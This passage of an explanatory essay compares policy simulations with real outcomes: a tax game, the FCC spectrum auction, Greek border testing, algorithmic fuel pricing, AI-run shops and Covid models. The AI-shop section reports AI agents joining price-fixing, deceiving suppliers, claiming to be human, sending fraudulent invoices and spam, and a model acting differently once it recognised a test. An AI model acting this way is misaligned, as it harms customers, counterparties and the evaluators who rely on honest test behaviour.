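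The rule divides 100% equally at 200 units, 32% at 190 and 10% at 180. In a second experiment, players earned as much under this rule as under the AI planner, with less inequality. Players later earned more under a retrained planner than under the simple rule, but again less equally, and they clearly preferred the simple rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand. The comparison slightly favored the simple rule, because players read how it worked but learned only the planner's goal. Even so, a government choosing between the two would have good reasons to pick the simple rule, because it could explain how the rule works.

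To check whether people would learn to exploit the planner with more practice, the researchers had 80 groups play three games in a row. Earnings rose from game to game under the planner and fell under the proportional rule.

The results transferred because the virtual players behaved almost exactly like the real ones. They even predicted how people would respond to the simple rule, which was not in their training data. But the people in the test played the same game, for similar money, as the people the virtual players had imitated. A government cannot rehearse a tax reform in this way. Tacchetti and colleagues describe the problem as a paradox, since a designer needs a good model of how people respond to a rule to find the rule, but needs the rule to build the model. One solution is to alternate between collecting data and improving the rule. A project that did this started from a random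 rule and took about seven cycles to find one more popular than strong rules designed by people.

They also warn that people who know their choices will train the planner may try to influence it. Online players have little to gain from this, but a large company facing a new tax could gain a lot.

### An auction that the government had to get right once

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used simulation for a much larger decision. In 2016 and 2017 it ran an auction to move part of the airwaves from television to mobile phones. It had to buy out enough television stations, sell the freed frequencies to phone companies, and fit the remaining stations into fewer channels without interference.

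The designers, who included the economists Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal and the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown, simulated the auction many times. Only the owners knew what their stations were worth to them, so the designers had to make up plausible values. They used the simulations to compare draft rules and to produce practice problems for a program that checked whether a set of stations would fit.

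The auction first offered each station's owner a high price for giving up the station's place on the air, then lowered the offers round by round. An owner who thought the offer too low could leave the auction and keep broadcasting. Before lowering an offer, the program checked whether the station would still fit alongside those that had left. If not, the offer stayed the same, and the owner received that amount if the auction closed. As in a second-price auction, the owner of a single station had no reason to bluff and could leave once the offer fell below the station's value.

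The check covered nearly 3,000 stations and more than two million restrictions. The program could solve about 99% of the practice problems within a minute. When the program ran out of time, the FCC treated the station as one that would not fit. This could make the auction more expensive, but it could never leave a broadcaster without a channel.

The simulations didn't have to predict prices, because the rules said what would happen if the two sides were too far apart. The FCC would aim for less spectrum and try again, which it did three times:

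| Stage | Spectrum to clear | Cost of buying out stations | Phone companies' bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 MHz | $86.4 billion | $23.1 billion |
| 2 | 114 MHz | $54.6 billion | $21.5 billion |
| 3 | 108 MHz | $40.3 billion | $19.7 billion |
| 4 | 84 MHz | $10.05 billion | $19.8 billion |

A plan committing the government to clear 126 MHz would have failed badly. In the actual auction, the government paid 175 broadcasters and had more than $7 billion left for the Treasury.

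Some owners found a way round the design, because its incentive to be honest held only for owners with one station. Investment firms had bought up stations before the auction, and an owner of several stations can hold one back so that the FCC needs the others more. The economists Ulrich Doraszelski, Katja Seim, Michael Sinkinson and Peichun Wang simulated the auction and estimated that this tactic could raise payments substantially. Nobody can compare the result with a real auction under different rules, because the FCC held it only once and the nearly 1,000 stations that changed channels won't change back.

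### Greece tests travellers without a simulator

In the summer of 2020, Greece reopened to tourists with enough Covid tests for only about one in six arriving households. A system called Eva chose whom to test. Travellers filled in a form the day before they arrived, and Eva grouped them by country, region, age and sex. Test results came back within about two days, and Eva used them to update its estimate of how common infections were in each group.

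Eva learned from test results at the border, without a simulator of the pandemic, but it could not test only the groups with the most known infections. Suppose 4 in 1,000 travellers from one region have tested positive, and 0 in 20 from another. The second region could still have the higher infection rate, because if 1% of its travellers are infected, 20 tests will miss them all 82% of the time. Eva therefore set aside some tests for groups with few results. This avoided the error in Parikh and colleagues' example, where the HIV vans never visited a zone that the simulator had ranked low.

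Hamsa Bastani, Kimon Drakopoulos and colleagues, who built Eva with Greek health officials, reported the results in *Nature* in 2021. They estimated that from August to October Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as choosing travellers by their countries' published figures, such as cases per head. Greece did not run the other methods alongside Eva, so the researchers estimated these differences from Eva's own data. They could do this because Eva deliberately tested travellers from groups with little data.

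Conditions were unusually good for Eva to learn while in use. Everyone agreed that finding infected travellers was useful, a poor choice wasted only a few tests, and the system could correct itself within days. A finance ministry would need decades to learn about taxes this way.

### Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

Sometimes a bad result carries over from a simulation to the real world. In 2020 the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello simulated a market in which the competing sellers were simple reinforcement-learning programs. Each program set a price every round to maximize its own profit. The programs could not communicate and were not instructed to cooperate.

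The researchers measured the result on a scale from competition to monopoly:

profit gain = (learned profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If sellers would earn 100 each under competition and 200 each by acting as a monopoly, earning 180 counts as a gain of 80%. The programs typically reached 70–90%. Prices stayed high because each program had learned that undercutting the other was unprofitable. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in the next round, and then both gradually raised their prices again.

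Critics pointed out that the programs needed around 850,000 rounds to settle. With a new price every minute, that would take about 19 months, and a real market would change a lot in that time. Some later work suggested that such programs may settle on high prices only because they stop experimenting too early.

German fuel stations must report every price change to a public database, and pricing software became widely available to them around 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu did not know which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden shifts to more frequent, smaller price changes and faster reactions to rivals. Stations with no competitors nearby did not raise their margins after such a shift. Where two stations competed, margins rose by more than a quarter if both had adopted the software, and did not rise if only one had.

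The increase appeared about a year after adoption, which fits the idea that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other. The researchers could not see inside the software, so they can't rule out other causes, such as changes managers made after getting the tool. But better software alone would not explain why a station's margins depended on whether its rival had adopted it too. Each program did well on its own score, but drivers paid more, and none of the scores included their costs.

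### A simulated shop and real ones

Running a shop is a small version of running an economy, and developers have tested the same kinds of AI models on simulated and real shops. In *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), language models ran a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs. Every model also had runs that failed, for example because it misread a delivery schedule and never recovered.

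In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small, real shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with help from Andon Labs, the company behind the simulator. According to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), the shopkeeper lost money and at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Employees also talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss. Andon Labs' simulated customers followed a formula when buying, so the simulator did not test how an AI would respond to people who ask for discounts as a joke.

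The shop did better with newer models and tools. The Decoder reports that it became profitable in its second phase, with branches in New York and London, although people could still manipulate it and it still made legal mistakes. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that another Andon Labs machine went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded the AI to give away everything in stock.

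Andon Labs used these experiences to build a harder simulator, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which suppliers may cheat or go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. A model starts with $500, and its score is its bank balance after a simulated year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average on the September 2026 leaderboard, at $15,515. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could reach about $63,000, four times as much (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*).

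Some high scores came from behaviour that no shop should copy. In a version where several models compete at the same location, Claude Opus 5 joined price-fixing schemes after recognizing that they might be illegal, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It also broke 11 truces and paid $8.54 in refunds over six runs. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the three newer models did not collude, but all deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol, for example, kept goods it hadn't paid for. The simulated suppliers couldn't sue or warn other suppliers, and the score measured only money.

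Models can also notice that they are in a simulator. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 remembered the Vending-Bench paper, including that every product has a price elasticity and a base level of sales. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It placed only small orders, so it did not get wholesale prices, and it came twelfth. Its score may be a poor guide to how it would run a shop that it believed was real.

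Real shops run by recent models have mostly struggled to find customers, which the simulator supplies automatically. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described two promising first weeks at a Stockholm café run by an AI called Mona. Six months later, Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026) found that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that running the AI often cost at least as much as the café took in that day. Many of the early customers had probably come out of curiosity, and a two-week trial would have given a misleading result.

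Luna, the AI manager of a San Francisco store, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it wrote and needed a reminder, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026).

The agents with the least supervision behaved worst. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave seven models $300 and a computer each, and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. One sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it had not done, which Bottleneck Labs cancelled at once. Another collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and sent them spam. The seven models earned nothing in total.

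In December 2026 Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* published the results of a stricter test. Three leading models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece. Cold calls and spam were against the rules. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Average profit per business | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | −$89 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | −$203 | 11 |
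| Gemini 4 Neon | −$256 | 1 |

All 15 businesses lost money, even without counting the cost of running the models. The winning model sold nothing and spent little, and all three models would have done better by not opening any businesses. Claude made nearly all the sales, worth $698, but spent more than that on advertising and other costs.

These results look bad partly because the test lasted only 77 hours. Few human founders make a profit that quickly, and no people took part for comparison. Still, earning $15,000 in a simulator with steady demand was poor evidence that a model could find its own customers. Andon Labs now also turns the records of real cafés and shops into tests that developers can repeat (Petersson 2026, *Vending-Bench*).

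### The pandemic models that people did not follow

The best-known dispute over a policy simulator began on 16 March 2020, when Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published a Covid-19 forecast. Their model simulated individual people in households, schools and workplaces. It predicted about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything, and about 250,000 under moderate measures, with hospitals still overwhelmed. The report recommended much stricter measures, and the UK locked down a week later.

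Nobody could check the figure of 510,000, because it assumed that people would not respond, and they did. The report called a complete lack of response unlikely. Critics often treated the number as a failed forecast anyway.

Other objections had more substance. The code was old and hard to read, and many programmers doubted its results. In June 2020 the Cambridge scientist Stephen Eglen reran it and reproduced the report's main results. This showed that the program did what the team said, but not that it was right about the epidemic. In 2021 Wouter Edeling and colleagues published a test of the model's 940 parameters in *Nature Computational Science*. The output was most sensitive to 19 of them, and the model could magnify uncertainty about these by up to 300%. It also fitted the observed deaths poorly, even when the researchers allowed for that uncertainty.

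Sweden provided a better test, because it never had a full lockdown. In April 2020 researchers adapted the Imperial approach to Sweden and estimated that the existing strategy would lead to about 96,000 deaths and require 40 times the normal intensive care capacity. By the start of July, around 5,500 people had died. The forecast was some 17 times too high, probably in large part because Swedes had greatly reduced their travel and contacts without being ordered to. The model had allowed for the government's measures but not for how much people would change their behaviour on their own out of fear.

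The forecast was still right that more people would die under Sweden's approach. Deaths per head were about five times as high as in Denmark, which locked down earlier. The model was useful for judging whether stricter rules would save lives, but very misleading for weighing those lives against closed schools and lost jobs. Many epidemic models now account for people becoming more careful as deaths rise.

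### How the conditions compare

The table sets out the conditions in each case. Reversibility means how easily the people in charge could undo a mistake.

| Case | Rules | State | Score | Speed of feedback | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Economist's tax game | Fixed, but players found new tactics | Skills set by the researchers, plans hidden | Two formulas that the researchers chose | Minutes | Complete: start a new game |
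| Shared pool | Fixed | Pool and returns visible, intentions hidden | Total earnings, though players also cared about fairness | Minutes | Complete |
| Spectrum auction | Fixed, but owners bought stations in advance | Interference known, station values private | Spectrum cleared and money raised | Rounds within a day, stages over months | Very low |
| Greek border tests | Steady for weeks, while the virus spread | Infections hidden but sampled daily | Infected travellers found | About two days | High: change the next day's tests |
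| Fuel-station pricing | Rivals can change their response at any time | Rivals' prices public, their software hidden | Each station's profit, not drivers' costs | Minutes for sales, about a year for margins | High for prices, once someone notices |
| AI-run shops | Customers and staff try new tactics | Demand largely unknown | Profit | Days to months | High for prices, low for a dismissed worker |
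| Pandemic models | People changed their behaviour unprompted | Most infections unseen | Deaths weighed against freedom and income, with no agreement | Weeks | Possible for a lockdown, impossible for deaths |
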